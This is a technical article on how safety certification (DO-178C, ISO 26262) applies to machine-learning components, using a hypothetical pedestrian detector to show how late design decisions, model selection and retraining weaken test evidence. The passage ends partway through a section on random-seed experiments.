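# Certifying machine learning systems whose design decisions emerge during development

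## How safety-critical systems are certified and what a learned component changes

Safety certification is a procedure in which a third party gives written assurance that a product, process or service meets stated requirements. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021), a review of 217 research papers, uses this definition. A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or severely damage property or the environment. Examples include aircraft, cars, industrial machines and many medical devices.

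The third party differs by industry. In civil aviation it is a public authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). European authorities also approve each type of car before sale, whereas American carmakers themselves declare that their vehicles meet federal standards. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews the riskier medical devices, and in the European Union independent organisations called notified bodies do much of that work. Engineers often use "certification" more loosely. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the French aviation, rail and car industries, uses the term whether or not an outside authority takes part. This broad sense is convenient for comparing industries.

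Conventional certification starts from a specification, a written statement of what a component must do, and checks that the design, code and tests follow from it. This process is poorly suited to a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Developers fix much of that behaviour through choices about data, labels, training and model selection that the specification leaves open (the design latitude). Many of these are late-emerging decisions, which developers make, or can only make, once development has begun to produce results.

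### From a hazard to a line of code

Engineers usually begin by identifying what could go wrong, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). They then estimate how likely and how bad it would be, choose safeguards, write safety requirements, and design the system to meet them. Finally, they check whether they built the system according to its specification (verification) and whether it was the right system to build (validation).

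Engineers draw this sequence as a V. The left arm shows them refining the system's requirements into requirements for each component and then into a design. Coding is at the bottom. The right arm shows them testing the components and then the whole system, each against the requirements at the same height on the left.

A 2009 FAA handbook on requirements uses an infant incubator to show how a system's safety requirement is divided among its parts. The hazard is prolonged exposure to unsafe heat or cold. The analysts class it as catastrophic and require that it occur less than once in a billion hours of operation (10⁻⁹ per hour). Four functions could each cause it: the temperature sensor, the nurse's control panel, the thermostat and the heater. Each is therefore allowed 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour. A thermostat that reliable would be very expensive, so the engineers add a separate monitor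 that sounds an alarm when the temperature leaves a safe range. A broken thermostat now causes harm only if there is a second failure, so the thermostat, the heater and the monitor each need only stay below 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, a limit 50,000 times looser.

Adding the monitor creates new requirements. The infant should be out within 15 seconds of the temperature leaving the safe range, and a nurse on normal watch needs 10 seconds to remove the infant, so the alarm must sound within 5. Nobody could have written this requirement at the outset, because the design had no alarm then. Later the designers propose putting the monitor inside the thermostat to save money. The safety analysts extend their assessment to the new design and accept it on condition that the two functions still fail independently, which may require separate power supplies.

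The 5-second limit is a derived requirement, one that arises from a design decision rather than from a higher-level requirement, and it goes back for safety review. Ordinary engineering handles late decisions this way, and DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, requires it. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), written for the agency's own engineers, explains that developers must define each derived requirement, give the reason it exists, and pass it to the people responsible for the whole system, including those who assess its safety. FAA reviewers then look for explicit feedback from those people. A later change to the software triggers the same two-way exchange about its effect on system requirements. Australia's military aviation regulator, DASA, also expects software safety work to trace both requirements that come from design decisions and those set at system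 level.

Under DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, engineers tended to recognise a derived requirement by its lack of a link to any higher-level requirement. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the revision, explains that the test is now whether a requirement specifies behaviour beyond what the higher-level requirements specify, so a requirement can count as derived even if it has such a link.

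### Levels, traces and coverage

Because no one can test software for a billion hours before release, aviation relies on development assurance, meaning planned activities meant to show that errors in requirements and design have been found and corrected. DO-178C defines five assurance levels, which set how rigorous these activities must be. Level A applies where a software error could contribute to a catastrophic failure, usually the loss of the aircraft. Levels B, C and D correspond to hazardous, major and minor failures, and level E, for errors with no effect on safety, has no objectives. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 uses a different scale, which combines severity with how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. According to Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, there is no official conversion between the two scales.

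Traceability is one of the two checks most relevant to a learned component. It means recording a link from each requirement to the design element that meets it and the test that checks it. A reviewer can follow these links from the requirements to see whether the developers have implemented every one, or start from any line of code and find out why it is there.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. The strictest form, modified condition/decision coverage, is compulsory at level A. For example, if a line of code applies the brakes when a pedestrian is ahead and the gap is closing, the tests must show that each of the two conditions can change the outcome by itself. This takes three cases: both true, only the first true, and only the second true. Under DO-178C, only tests written from requirements count towards coverage. This rule makes coverage useful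 for finding behaviour that no requirement calls for. If tests for every requirement still leave a block of code untouched, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, the code is deliberately switched off, or the code should not be there.

*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, sets out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. At level D, the argument rests on two premises: the software's requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system's requirements, and the finished program satisfies the software's requirements. If the first premise is false, a program can meet its own requirements and still do the wrong thing. The argument also depends on a separate safety process that receives the derived requirements. In many places, Holloway and Graydon could find no explanation in the standard or its supporting document of why the listed checks should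 be enough. Anyone adapting the standard to a learned component therefore has to work out what each check was for before judging whether a substitute does the same job.

### Building a pedestrian detector

A car's automatic emergency braking system might use a camera-based detector to recognise when a person is in the way. This example and its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any manufacturer's product. A fairly good requirement would be that, on lit urban roads at up to 60 km/h, the detector shall find at least 99% of pedestrians between 5 and 50 metres ahead, and the car shall brake without cause no more than once in 100,000 km.

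The team first has to define the task, including what counts as a pedestrian. A person pushing a bicycle presumably does, but the team must also decide about a child on a scooter or someone in a wheelchair. It then defines the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. "Lit urban roads" describes some of these conditions but omits rain on the lens and low winter sun. Adding more text helps only up to a point. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of runways, whose possible appearances nobody can fully describe in words. Engineers therefore collect millions of images and assume that the data will complete the requirement.

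Data collection can change the requirement itself. The National Academies describe designers gathering some trial data, training on it, and plotting accuracy against the amount of data. The designers then use this learning curve to set the accuracy target, weighing the cost of more data against the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the car. On this account, the 99% in the requirement may itself be decided late in development.

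People draw boxes around the pedestrians in each test image, following labelling rules. Suppose the rules exclude anyone more than 80% hidden behind a parked car, and 300 of the 10,000 pedestrians in the test set are hidden to that degree. The detector finds 9,650 of the 9,700 visible people and 60 of the 300 hidden ones. It scores 99.5% and passes if the hidden people are left out, but scores 97.1% and fails if they are included. Whether the same detector meets the same requirement therefore depends on a labelling rule, and the people that rule excludes may be about to step out from behind a car.

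Delseny and colleagues distinguish the errors that architecture, data and training settings each introduce. Let *f* be the ideal detector, which is unknown. Choosing an architecture restricts the team to a family of functions, and the best member of that family, *h*\*, still differs from *f* (approximation error). Because the training set is finite, the member that fits it best, *ĥ*, differs somewhat from *h*\* (estimation error). Training may then stop before reaching *ĥ*, at *h′* (optimisation error). The car uses *h′*, which can differ from *f* because of all three errors.

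The loss function, the score that a system is trained to minimise, determines how much each mistake counts. By default it averages over all examples, and the National Academies warn that this improves accuracy in common cases but reduces it in rare ones. Developers can correct for this by giving some cases more weight. Somebody then has to decide how much missing a child at dusk counts relative to missing an adult at noon, and that decision will probably be recorded as a number in a configuration file.

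Vidot and colleagues call the design stage more iterative than sequential, with developers alternating between training and validation until they freeze a model. They may train dozens of models and keep one, estimating its performance on new cases with a test set kept out of training.

Late in development, the team chooses the detector's decision threshold, which is the confidence score at which the car reacts. At 50 km/h, driving 100,000 km takes 2,000 hours, and a camera running at 30 frames a second records 216 million frames in that time. If a single frame could trigger the brakes, a limit of one false braking per 100,000 km would allow only one bad frame in 216 million. Hardly any team would attempt that. A team would more likely require a detection in, say, five consecutive frames, which delays braking by about 0.13 seconds, or just under two metres of travel. Finally, the engineers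 compress the network to fit the car's chip, for instance by storing its weights at lower precision, so the network in the car differs slightly from the one they selected.

The table lists ten such decisions for the imaginary detector. Its last two columns give plausible findings, which will differ in other projects.

| Decision | When | What prompts it | Does the requirement settle it? | Usual record |
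| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who counts as a pedestrian | At the start, again during labelling | Annotators meet a child on a scooter | Partly | First version yes, revisions less surely |
| Operational design domain | At the start, narrowed after first tests | Poor results in rain or low sun | Mostly | Yes |
| Where and when to film | Early, with later additions | Weak results on night scenes | Rarely | The files, seldom the reasons |
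| When to box a half-hidden person | During labelling | Annotators disagree | No | Labelling guide, if anyone kept the old versions |
| Architecture | After early trials | Accuracy and speed on trial data | No | Yes, in the code; rejected options seldom |
| Weights in the loss function | Between training runs | Missed children or distant people | No | A number in a configuration file |
| Learning rate, training length, random seed | Every run | Validation scores | No | Automatic log without reasons |
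| Which trained model to keep | After many runs | Several near-equal scores | Only as a minimum score | The winner, seldom the others |
| Decision threshold and number of frames | Late, often on the test track | Needless braking | Partly, through the two error limits | The value, sometimes the reason |
| Numerical precision after compression | Last, on the car's chip | The network runs too slowly | Only through a time limit | Build settings |

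### Where the standard checks lose their force

A learned component weakens traceability most. In hand-written software, a reviewer can name the requirement behind a line of code. A trained network is a long expression of multiplications and additions, and Vidot and colleagues point out that its learned parameters cannot be traced to any higher-level functional requirement. No weight in the pedestrian detector stands for "children" or "at night". Reviewers therefore cannot trace requirements down to the parameters to check that all are implemented, or trace parameters up to requirements to check that each has a purpose.

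*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives two explanations for why traceability fails for neural networks. The better one is that there is no low-level design between requirement and code, only a training process and a set of weights that the requirements do not specify. The other is that traceability assumes the same input always gives the same output, and neural networks violate that assumption. This second explanation is mostly wrong for a network whose weights are fixed, because it returns the same answer for the same image, apart from numerical differences caused by the hardware. Randomness enters during training, for example through the random seed.

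Structural coverage fails differently, because it becomes too easy to achieve. Every input passes through much the same multiplications, so a single test input can run nearly all of a typical network's code. *DeepXplore* (2017) measured this with ten randomly picked inputs for each network, which reached 100% code coverage on all five datasets, including handwritten digits, photographs, driving scenes and malware. Full code coverage therefore doesn't show whether a network will behave in unwanted ways.

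The paper proposed counting activated neurons instead. The same ten inputs never activated more than 34% of the neurons, and less than 4% in the driving networks, so this looks like a more demanding test. But *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) reports that a few inputs are usually enough for high neuron coverage, and cites studies that found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified natural images. There was a correlation for adversarial inputs, which are images altered on purpose to fool the network. Goodloe, of NASA, calls this kind of coverage easy to achieve and "not very meaningful" in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*. A more basic problem is that an idle neuron doesn't point to a missing requirement the way an unused block of code does, so an engineer who finds one has no requirement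 to trace it to.

Tests written from requirements also need a definition of the right answer. Goodloe calls this an actionable specification, one precise enough to check a program against, and he doubts anyone can write one for recognising a hummingbird. Test images labelled by people take its place, so the right answer depends on the rule used to label them. Such tests can also pass a component that is right for the wrong reason. The National Academies mention a classifier that told bears from dogs by the snow in the background. It would have passed a test whose photographs also showed bears in snow.

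This does not hold for every learned component. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a case in which complete lookup tables already define the right output. The network is compared with the tables at every point of a discretised input space, and each deviation is stored, so no point on that grid goes untested. The guarantee is only as good as the tables, and the method needs an input space small enough to check in full. A one-megapixel greyscale image with 256 shades has 256 to the power of a million possible values, a number with about 2.4 million digits, and no table of correct answers exists for them. Certifying a learned component therefore depends mainly on whether someone can write down what it should do, and less on whether it uses a neural network.

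The procedure for derived requirements works better here than the other checks, at least in principle. The five-frame rule adds behaviour that no higher requirement mentions and uses up two metres of braking distance, so it is a derived requirement in the ordinary sense, and safety analysts could review it as they reviewed the incubator's alarm. The 80% labelling rule also qualifies under the revised definition, since it goes beyond "find pedestrians". But the procedure starts only when somebody recognises a choice as a requirement and writes it down. A software engineer knows that adding an alarm is a design decision, but a supervisor answering an annotator's question about a half-hidden leg may not realise that they are making one too.

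### Frozen models and models that keep learning

All of this assumes a model that its developers froze before release. Vidot and colleagues and Delseny and colleagues both restrict themselves to this case, known as offline learning, as a reasonable first step. The restriction ensures that the model tested is the model deployed. For such models, Vidot and colleagues expect no change to European aviation law, which they summarize as requiring a system to safely perform its intended function under all foreseeable conditions. They see a gap in the standards that developers use to show compliance. EASA has since begun to fill that gap with guidance that extends the V-shaped development process into a W.

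With online learning, the model keeps adjusting its weights in use. The test results then apply only to an earlier version of the component, and two cars that were identical when they left the factory may later brake differently.

Most products that "keep learning" do so through a series of releases, each of them frozen. The National Academies argue that any system in an open world, where new kinds of vehicle or object keep turning up, needs an outer loop in which engineers collect the novelties, retrain the model and verify it again. When electric scooters appear on the pavements, for example, the pedestrian-detection team films them, decides whether a rider counts as a pedestrian, retrains, picks a new model and probably changes the threshold. That reopens most of the decisions in the table, and the new model may miss people the old one detected.

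## Theoretical arguments: why requirements cannot settle a learned design in advance

The pedestrian-detection team reopened its decisions because electric scooters appeared on the pavements. Even if the streets never changed, a written requirement would leave much of a learned component's design open. Some functions have no complete definition, training data can fill only part of the gap, and developers have to train a model to find out what accuracy they can reach. This is mostly true of all engineering, which is the usual objection, but late choices also weaken the test evidence for a learned component, by an amount that is easy to calculate.

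### Functions with no complete definition

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, uses the V-shaped process, whose checks work only if the specification is complete. Following earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) argues that perception may not meet this condition. A car has to recognise categories that people invented, such as "pedestrian", and there is some evidence that rules define such categories only partly and that examples are needed to define the rest.

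Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, try to write the definition down. A complete one would consist of conditions that every pedestrian meets and nothing else does. Having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected and upright, is a sufficient condition, since anything that fits is very probably a pedestrian. But a person in a wheelchair doesn't fit, and neither does someone whose head is behind a van. Being less than 8 feet tall is a necessary condition, but dogs and postboxes meet it too. (The 2017 paper put the limit at 9 feet, so even this number was somebody's choice.)

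The sufficient condition also has what Salay and Czarnecki call a grounding problem. To check it against an image, a program needs definitions of "leg", "arm" and "torso", which are no easier to write than a definition of "pedestrian".

They also estimated how many of the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends for software would remain usable without a specification or without a readable implementation, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the methods of each kind remain, even if engineers can read and understand the implementation. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, 97% of the testing methods remain but only 26% of the verification methods. These figures are shares of the recommended methods and don't measure lost safety. Neither figure covers a neural network for perception, which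 lacks a specification and also has an unreadable implementation.

These arguments don't apply to every function a car needs. Salay and Czarnecki contrast "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" with "detect obstacles within 10 metres". They think engineers could specify the second precisely and program it conventionally, using radar or lidar (laser ranging). Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a car that stops for all obstacles also stops for all pedestrians, although it may also stop for a drifting plastic bag. The substitution fails if the car can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to identify which is a person. Salay and Czarnecki would have developers formally decide at the start of a project whether to use machine learning, and rule it out for any safety requirement they can specify completely and program acceptably.

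### Partial specifications

For the remaining functions, Salay and Czarnecki ask developers to write the strongest partial specification they can, together with separate requirements for the data. A partial specification is a formal constraint on every input and its output. For example, it may require that whenever an input *I* meets a stated precondition, *I* and the output *F*(*I*) together meet a stated postcondition. Unlike a complete specification, which allows exactly one output for each legal input, a partial specification may allow several.

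Invariants, another form, require that a change *g* to the input leave the output the same: *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*). For example, moving the whole picture one pixel to the right should not change whether a figure is classified as a pedestrian, and neither should a change of season. Developers can also use context, for example by ruling out figures in shop windows, which may be mannequins. Knowledge about the distribution of pedestrians' heights can expose an odd dataset, though it can't show that any single answer is wrong.

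Developers can use such constraints to check data, choose an architecture, penalise violations during training, test the finished model and reject impossible outputs on the road. Invariants have the practical advantage that a tester only has to compare two outputs. Nobody needs to label the images, so the team can run the check on millions of frames.

Partial specifications rule out some bad designs but leave the choice among the rest open. A detector that always answers "no pedestrian" satisfies every invariant, and it also satisfies the height limit because it never calls anything tall a pedestrian. Only a sufficient condition would rule it out, and sufficient conditions have the grounding problem. Salay and Czarnecki suggest describing bodies with jointed wire-frame models, which a program can match against pixels, but developers still have to train such models partly from examples.

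### Training data as part of the specification

According to the National Academies, a set of training examples replaces a learned component's written functional specification. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports a similar view from the road-vehicle literature, that nobody can fully specify perception except by defining a training set, and that testing it is therefore generally incomplete.

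The National Academies add that the data will always be an incomplete specification, because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and lidar reading. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness. If the training set contains a person at 20 metres and the same person at 30 metres, the developers assume that the detector will also be right at 25. That assumption is reasonable for distance, but less reasonable where a small difference in the image should change the answer, as between a shopper behind glass and a mannequin.

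If pedestrians vary in ten ways that matter, such as clothing, posture, lighting and weather, with five values for each, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, combinations. If a particular combination occurs once per million pedestrians, a random sample of a million has a 37% chance of not containing it.

Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification. A specification can cover infinitely many inputs, while a training set covers only its own examples, which often include few dangerous situations. They also point out that training can't count as verification, because it is designed to fit the model to those examples.

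In practice the two positions are close, because both lead to written requirements for the data. The National Academies want developers to state how much data a component needs and along which dimensions it must vary. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes this as common practice where a formal design specification is not feasible. A reviewer can check a requirement such as "at least 5,000 pedestrians at dusk in the rain". But someone has to think of including dusk and rain, and developers often learn which dimensions matter from a trained model's mistakes. For components that detect novel objects or conditions outside the operational domain, the National Academies say that nobody can check before deployment whether the data vary in all the important ways.

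### Learning curves and accuracy targets

Even a team with a perfect definition of "pedestrian" would not know at the outset whether finding 99% of them was achievable. To find out, it needs a learning curve from trial training. The National Academies note that these curves often follow scaling laws, regular patterns that allow a team to extrapolate. A common form is

error = *c* + *a* × *n*⁻ᵇ

where *n* is the number of examples, *a* and *b* describe how quickly the error falls, and *c* is a floor that more data can't lower. The floor comes from noisy sensors, inconsistent labels and people the camera cannot see. While the curve is still improving, more data will help. Once it flattens, the team needs better sensors or labels, or a different requirement.

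Early measurements may not reveal the floor. Suppose the detector misses 8% of pedestrians after training on 10,000 examples and 4% after 100,000. If there is no floor, each tenfold increase in examples halves the error, and the team reaches its 1% target with 10 million. A curve with a floor of 1% fits the same two measurements exactly, but it gives an error of 1.55% at 10 million examples and never reaches the target. At a million examples the curves differ by only 0.3 percentage points (2.0% and 2.3%), so the team could label a million pedestrians and still be unsure whether its requirement was achievable.

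The safety assessment still limits which targets developers can adopt. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a target from the safety assessment of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The assessment limits failures caused by missed signs to 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, and Pai halves this because an average flight passes two signs. The system examines 12 successive images and confirms a sign if enough of them contain a detection. Pai uses this rule and the halved limit to calculate a tolerable miss rate for a single image.

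The confirmation rule is also a design choice, and it strongly affects how often the network can be allowed to miss the sign. If misses in the 12 images were independent, a rule requiring six detections would allow the network to miss the sign in about 12% of images. A rule requiring three would allow about 30%, but would cause more false alarms. Engineers can't judge this trade-off well until they have trained a network and seen how it errs. The safety assessment can therefore set the limit for the whole function in advance, but the network's own target depends on later decisions.

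### The objection that all design is emergent

Software engineers made most of these points long before deep learning. Swartout and Balzer argued in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (1982) that nobody can finish a specification before starting to build. Technology can force a change to the specification. For example, a programmer who stores a stack (a last-in, first-out list) in a fixed-size array limits its depth, which the specification may not have mentioned. An implementation can also suggest additions. Building a text editor's search command on an existing pattern-matching routine may give users wild-card searches that nobody had asked for.

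Four years later, Parnas and Clements argued in *A Rational Design Process* that no system had ever been developed by deriving its design from requirements in an orderly way, and that probably none ever would be. They gave seven reasons, including that customers don't know exactly what they want and that many details become known only during implementation, when some of them force the developers to backtrack.

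They recommended that developers fake an orderly process by writing the documents it would have produced, correcting them whenever the design changes, and recording each alternative they rejected, with the reasons. They said one purpose of a requirements document is to prevent programmers who don't know the application from making requirements decisions by accident.

The strongest objection to treating learned components as special is that regulators have certified aircraft software for decades, and if Parnas and Clements are right, none of it was derived in an orderly way from its requirements. Late design decisions therefore can't disqualify a learned component by themselves, and anyone who wants different rules for learned components has to identify another difference.

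The number of open choices is a weak explanation for why requirements cannot settle a learned design in advance, because a large conventional program contains far more decisions, down to individual lines of code. Delseny and colleagues list the choices that every learning project must make, each of which biases the result: how to collect data, the input space and dataset, the family of functions, the search algorithm, the loss function and the performance measures.

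A better version of the argument is that each design choice affects more of the behaviour in a learned system than in conventional software. A programmer who changes the incubator's alarm delay normally changes only the alarm, whereas retraining can change every weight in a network. Salay and colleagues explain that training usually searches for one of possibly many local optima, so a second run on the same data can give a different model. Controlled experiments have since measured how differently such models can behave even when their test scores are equal.

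Traceability is a more important difference, because the remedy that Parnas and Clements proposed depends on it. A reviewer can check whether code does what a tidied-up design document says. A similar document for a neural network might explain why the developers chose each dataset and setting, but nobody can check it against the weights. Mohseni and colleagues report that methods for interpreting networks have not been shown to provide complete traceability, and that designers mostly use them to improve a network rather than to support a safety assessment. The difference depends on the type of model, and the objection largely holds for a small decision tree because an engineer can read it line by line.

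Conventional and machine learning projects can both record their design decisions, but the record matters for different reasons. Parnas and Clements complained that programmers rarely explain their decisions. Training software can log every run automatically, though without the reasons. Parnas and Clements compared a tidied design to a published proof, whose readers care whether the theorem is true and not how the mathematician found it. A proof is equally valid after one failed attempt or a hundred, but the strength of a test score as evidence depends on how many other models the team tried.

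### The best of twenty candidates

Suppose a team trains 20 detectors, each with a true error of 5%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 cases. Their observed errors will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.69 percentage points. If the candidates' test errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 will be on average 1.87 standard deviations below the true value, at about 3.7%. If the team selects that detector and reports its test error, it will report about 3.7% for a detector that will get 5% of cases wrong in use.

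If the requirement is an error of at most 4%, each of these detectors has about an 8% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 80%.

Real candidates share training data and tend to fail on the same hard images, so their errors are not independent and the effect is smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the best observed error would average about 4.1%. A larger test set also reduces the effect. With 10,000 cases and independent errors, the best observed error would average 4.6%. Choosing the best scorer is still sensible, since candidates usually differ in quality and the winner is probably better than average. But the score used to select it is too optimistic an estimate of its performance.

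### Failure-free testing

For rarer failures, testers often ask for a run of cases without a single failure. Let *p* be the failure probability they want to rule out. A component that bad passes *n* independent cases with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is very close to e⁻ᵖⁿ. If the testers accept a chance *d* of passing it wrongly, they need e⁻ᵖⁿ ≤ *d*, so

*n* = ln(1/*d*) / *p*

With *p* = 0.0001 and *d* = 0.05, this comes to about 30,000 cases.

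If the team tests *k* candidates and will use one that passes, any of them could be the lucky one. The chance that at least one bad candidate passes is at most *k* × e⁻ᵖⁿ. Setting this equal to *d* gives

*n* = ln(*k*/*d*) / *p*

Twenty candidates therefore need about 60,000 cases. The table uses the same *p* and *d*. Its last column shows what happens if the team ignores *k* and uses only 30,000 cases, assuming that every candidate has a failure probability of exactly *p* and that the candidates' errors are independent.

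| Candidates tried | Failure-free cases needed | Chance that a bad candidate passes 30,000 cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30,000 | 5% |
| 20 | 60,000 | 64% |
| 100 | 76,000 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99,000 | Nearly 100% |

The number of test cases needed grows only with the logarithm of *k*, so allowing for a thousand candidates requires little more than three times as many cases as allowing for one. Ignoring the number of candidates makes the test nearly worthless. A reviewer who sees only the selected model can't tell which row of the table applies.

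The formula for *k* candidates holds even if their errors are correlated, but the cases must be independent of each other and represent actual use, and *p* must stay constant. Successive video frames are far from independent, since 30,000 of them at 30 frames a second cover less than 17 minutes of driving. An encounter with a new pedestrian is a better unit to count as a case. Testers must also recognise every failure. If one label in a thousand is wrong, 30,000 cases contain about 30 wrong labels, whereas a component with *p* = 0.0001 would fail only about three times. Developers must also not have used the test cases to build the candidates.

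A retrained model has to be tested from the first case again, because the earlier results are evidence about a different model. Suppose a detector fails on case 29,001 of 30,000, and the team retrains it and runs only the remaining 999 cases. If the new model still has a failure probability of 0.0001 per case, it has about a 90% chance of passing them all. Salay and colleagues cite the way models change under retraining as a reason earlier safety assessments are hard to reuse.

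Conventional software has the same problem in a milder form. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, so the only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is a long new run in which it causes no failure. Developers who retrain a whole network cannot argue, as a programmer who changed ten lines can, that the repair left the rest of the system alone.

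### Very rare failures

Classic results show the limits of software testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. At ten inputs a second, that allows a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Waiting for one failure of such a system would take over a million years on average with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

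They then asked whether debugging records could shorten the testing time. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first bug was removed to 0.08% after the sixth. Extrapolating this trend, they calculated that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met the requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command-and-control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up first, so the ones that remain are rare and each repair improves the program less. A team that retrains its detector on each failure it finds will probably see a similar pattern, because it will tend to find the common failures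 first.

These requirements are not absurdly strict. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at a catastrophic failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that readers of their earlier work had credited them with a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. They had claimed only that each kind of evidence has some limit, which varies with the system and the budget. Cheap computing has since made very long simulated tests possible, so the doubt is now about the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each output is right. A pedestrian detector's oracle is usually a set of human labels, or a simulator whose images may not look enough like a real street.

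Pai notes that aviation's current guidelines deliberately leave out failure probabilities for software, but expects regulators to require numerical targets for learned components. Those components would then need statistical evidence where traditional design checks are weakest. Numerical targets are feasible only if they are modest, so other parts of the system must usually catch the component's errors. For example, confirming the incubator's limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour at *d* = 0.05 would take 300,000 failure-free hours, or about four months with 100 units.

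### Fresh test data and limits on reuse

The most effective remedy is for the team to choose a model using one set of data, freeze the model, and test it once on cases nobody has used before. This brings *k* back to one, however many candidates the team discarded. The National Academies recommend that a separate verification team write its own data requirements and collect its own data. They also suggest having several teams develop requirements independently, since close agreement would be a sign that the requirements are valid.

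Fresh data alone are not enough if the team keeps trying until something passes. Twenty attempts on 20 new test sets of 30,000 cases still give a bad model 20 chances to pass by luck. A team that expects to retrain regularly can plan for this by giving the first attempt half of the accepted chance *d*, the second a quarter, and so on. The shares never add up to more than *d*, so the guarantee covers any number of attempts. With the same *p* and *d* as before, the first attempt needs about 37,000 new cases, the tenth about 99,000, and the first ten about 680,000 in total. That is a lot of data for a product with frequent releases. In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, under the heading "Design is never finished", Dietterich (2025) expects the releases to continue.

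Where new data cost too much, testers can reuse a test set if they limit what they reveal. If they tell developers only that a candidate failed, each new candidate depends on the test set only through the earlier failures, and the formula with *k* still holds. If they hand over the failing images, developers can train on them, and in the extreme case a model could pass by memorising the test set.

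Even partial feedback increases the number of test cases needed. If each failed candidate receives one of ten grades, then over 20 rounds the grades could lead the developers to any of about 10¹⁹ models. A guarantee that covers them all takes about 470,000 cases instead of 60,000. This is a worst case, since few developers would exploit the grades so thoroughly, but it gives testers a good reason to limit their feedback.

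These remedies deal with luck and selection, but none corrects a mistake in how the task is defined. If the verification team adopts the developers' rule of leaving out anyone more than 80% hidden, its fresh test set will leave out such people too.

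## Controlled experiments: repeating development with different choices

Two pedestrian detectors can score equally on a fresh test set even if one recognises people by their shape and the other relies partly on the pavement under their feet. The test would not reveal that the second may miss someone who steps into the road. Researchers study how common such hidden differences are by training many models on the same task, with small changes that no specification would mention, and comparing the results.

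### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define the problem formally. A training pipeline takes data from a distribution *P* and returns a predictor *f* from a family of functions *F*. Developers judge *f* by its risk, the average loss on new data from the same distribution:

*R*(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)]

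Here *X* is an input, *Y* is its correct label, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Developers estimate the risk on a held-out test set. The pipeline is underspecified if it could return any of a large set *F*\* of predictors whose risk is close to the best achievable. If these predictors behave differently on data from another distribution, the pipeline has no way of selecting the ones that perform well on it.

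The simplest example in the paper is an epidemic forecast. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this difference, but not β and *D* separately. For example, β = 0.7 with *D* = 2 and β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. In the standard epidemic model, about 5% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 30% with the second. In the paper's simulation, the forecast depended on which value of *D* the fitting algorithm happened to start from.

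A more familiar failure occurs when the training data reward the wrong behaviour. For instance, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around suspicious moles, and a network that uses the marks will score better on photographs that contain them. Every well-trained copy of the network should then have the same defect, whereas defects vary between copies from an underspecified pipeline. Training several copies can therefore help distinguish the two problems.

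D'Amour and colleagues compare the copies with stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test score doesn't cover. A stratified test scores subgroups separately, such as children and adults. A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as images from a new camera. A contrastive test changes one thing in an input and checks whether an invariant still holds.

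### Networks that differ only in their random seed

In the main image experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that starts the computer's sequence of random choices. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images, varying only the seed and how they initialized the new weights.

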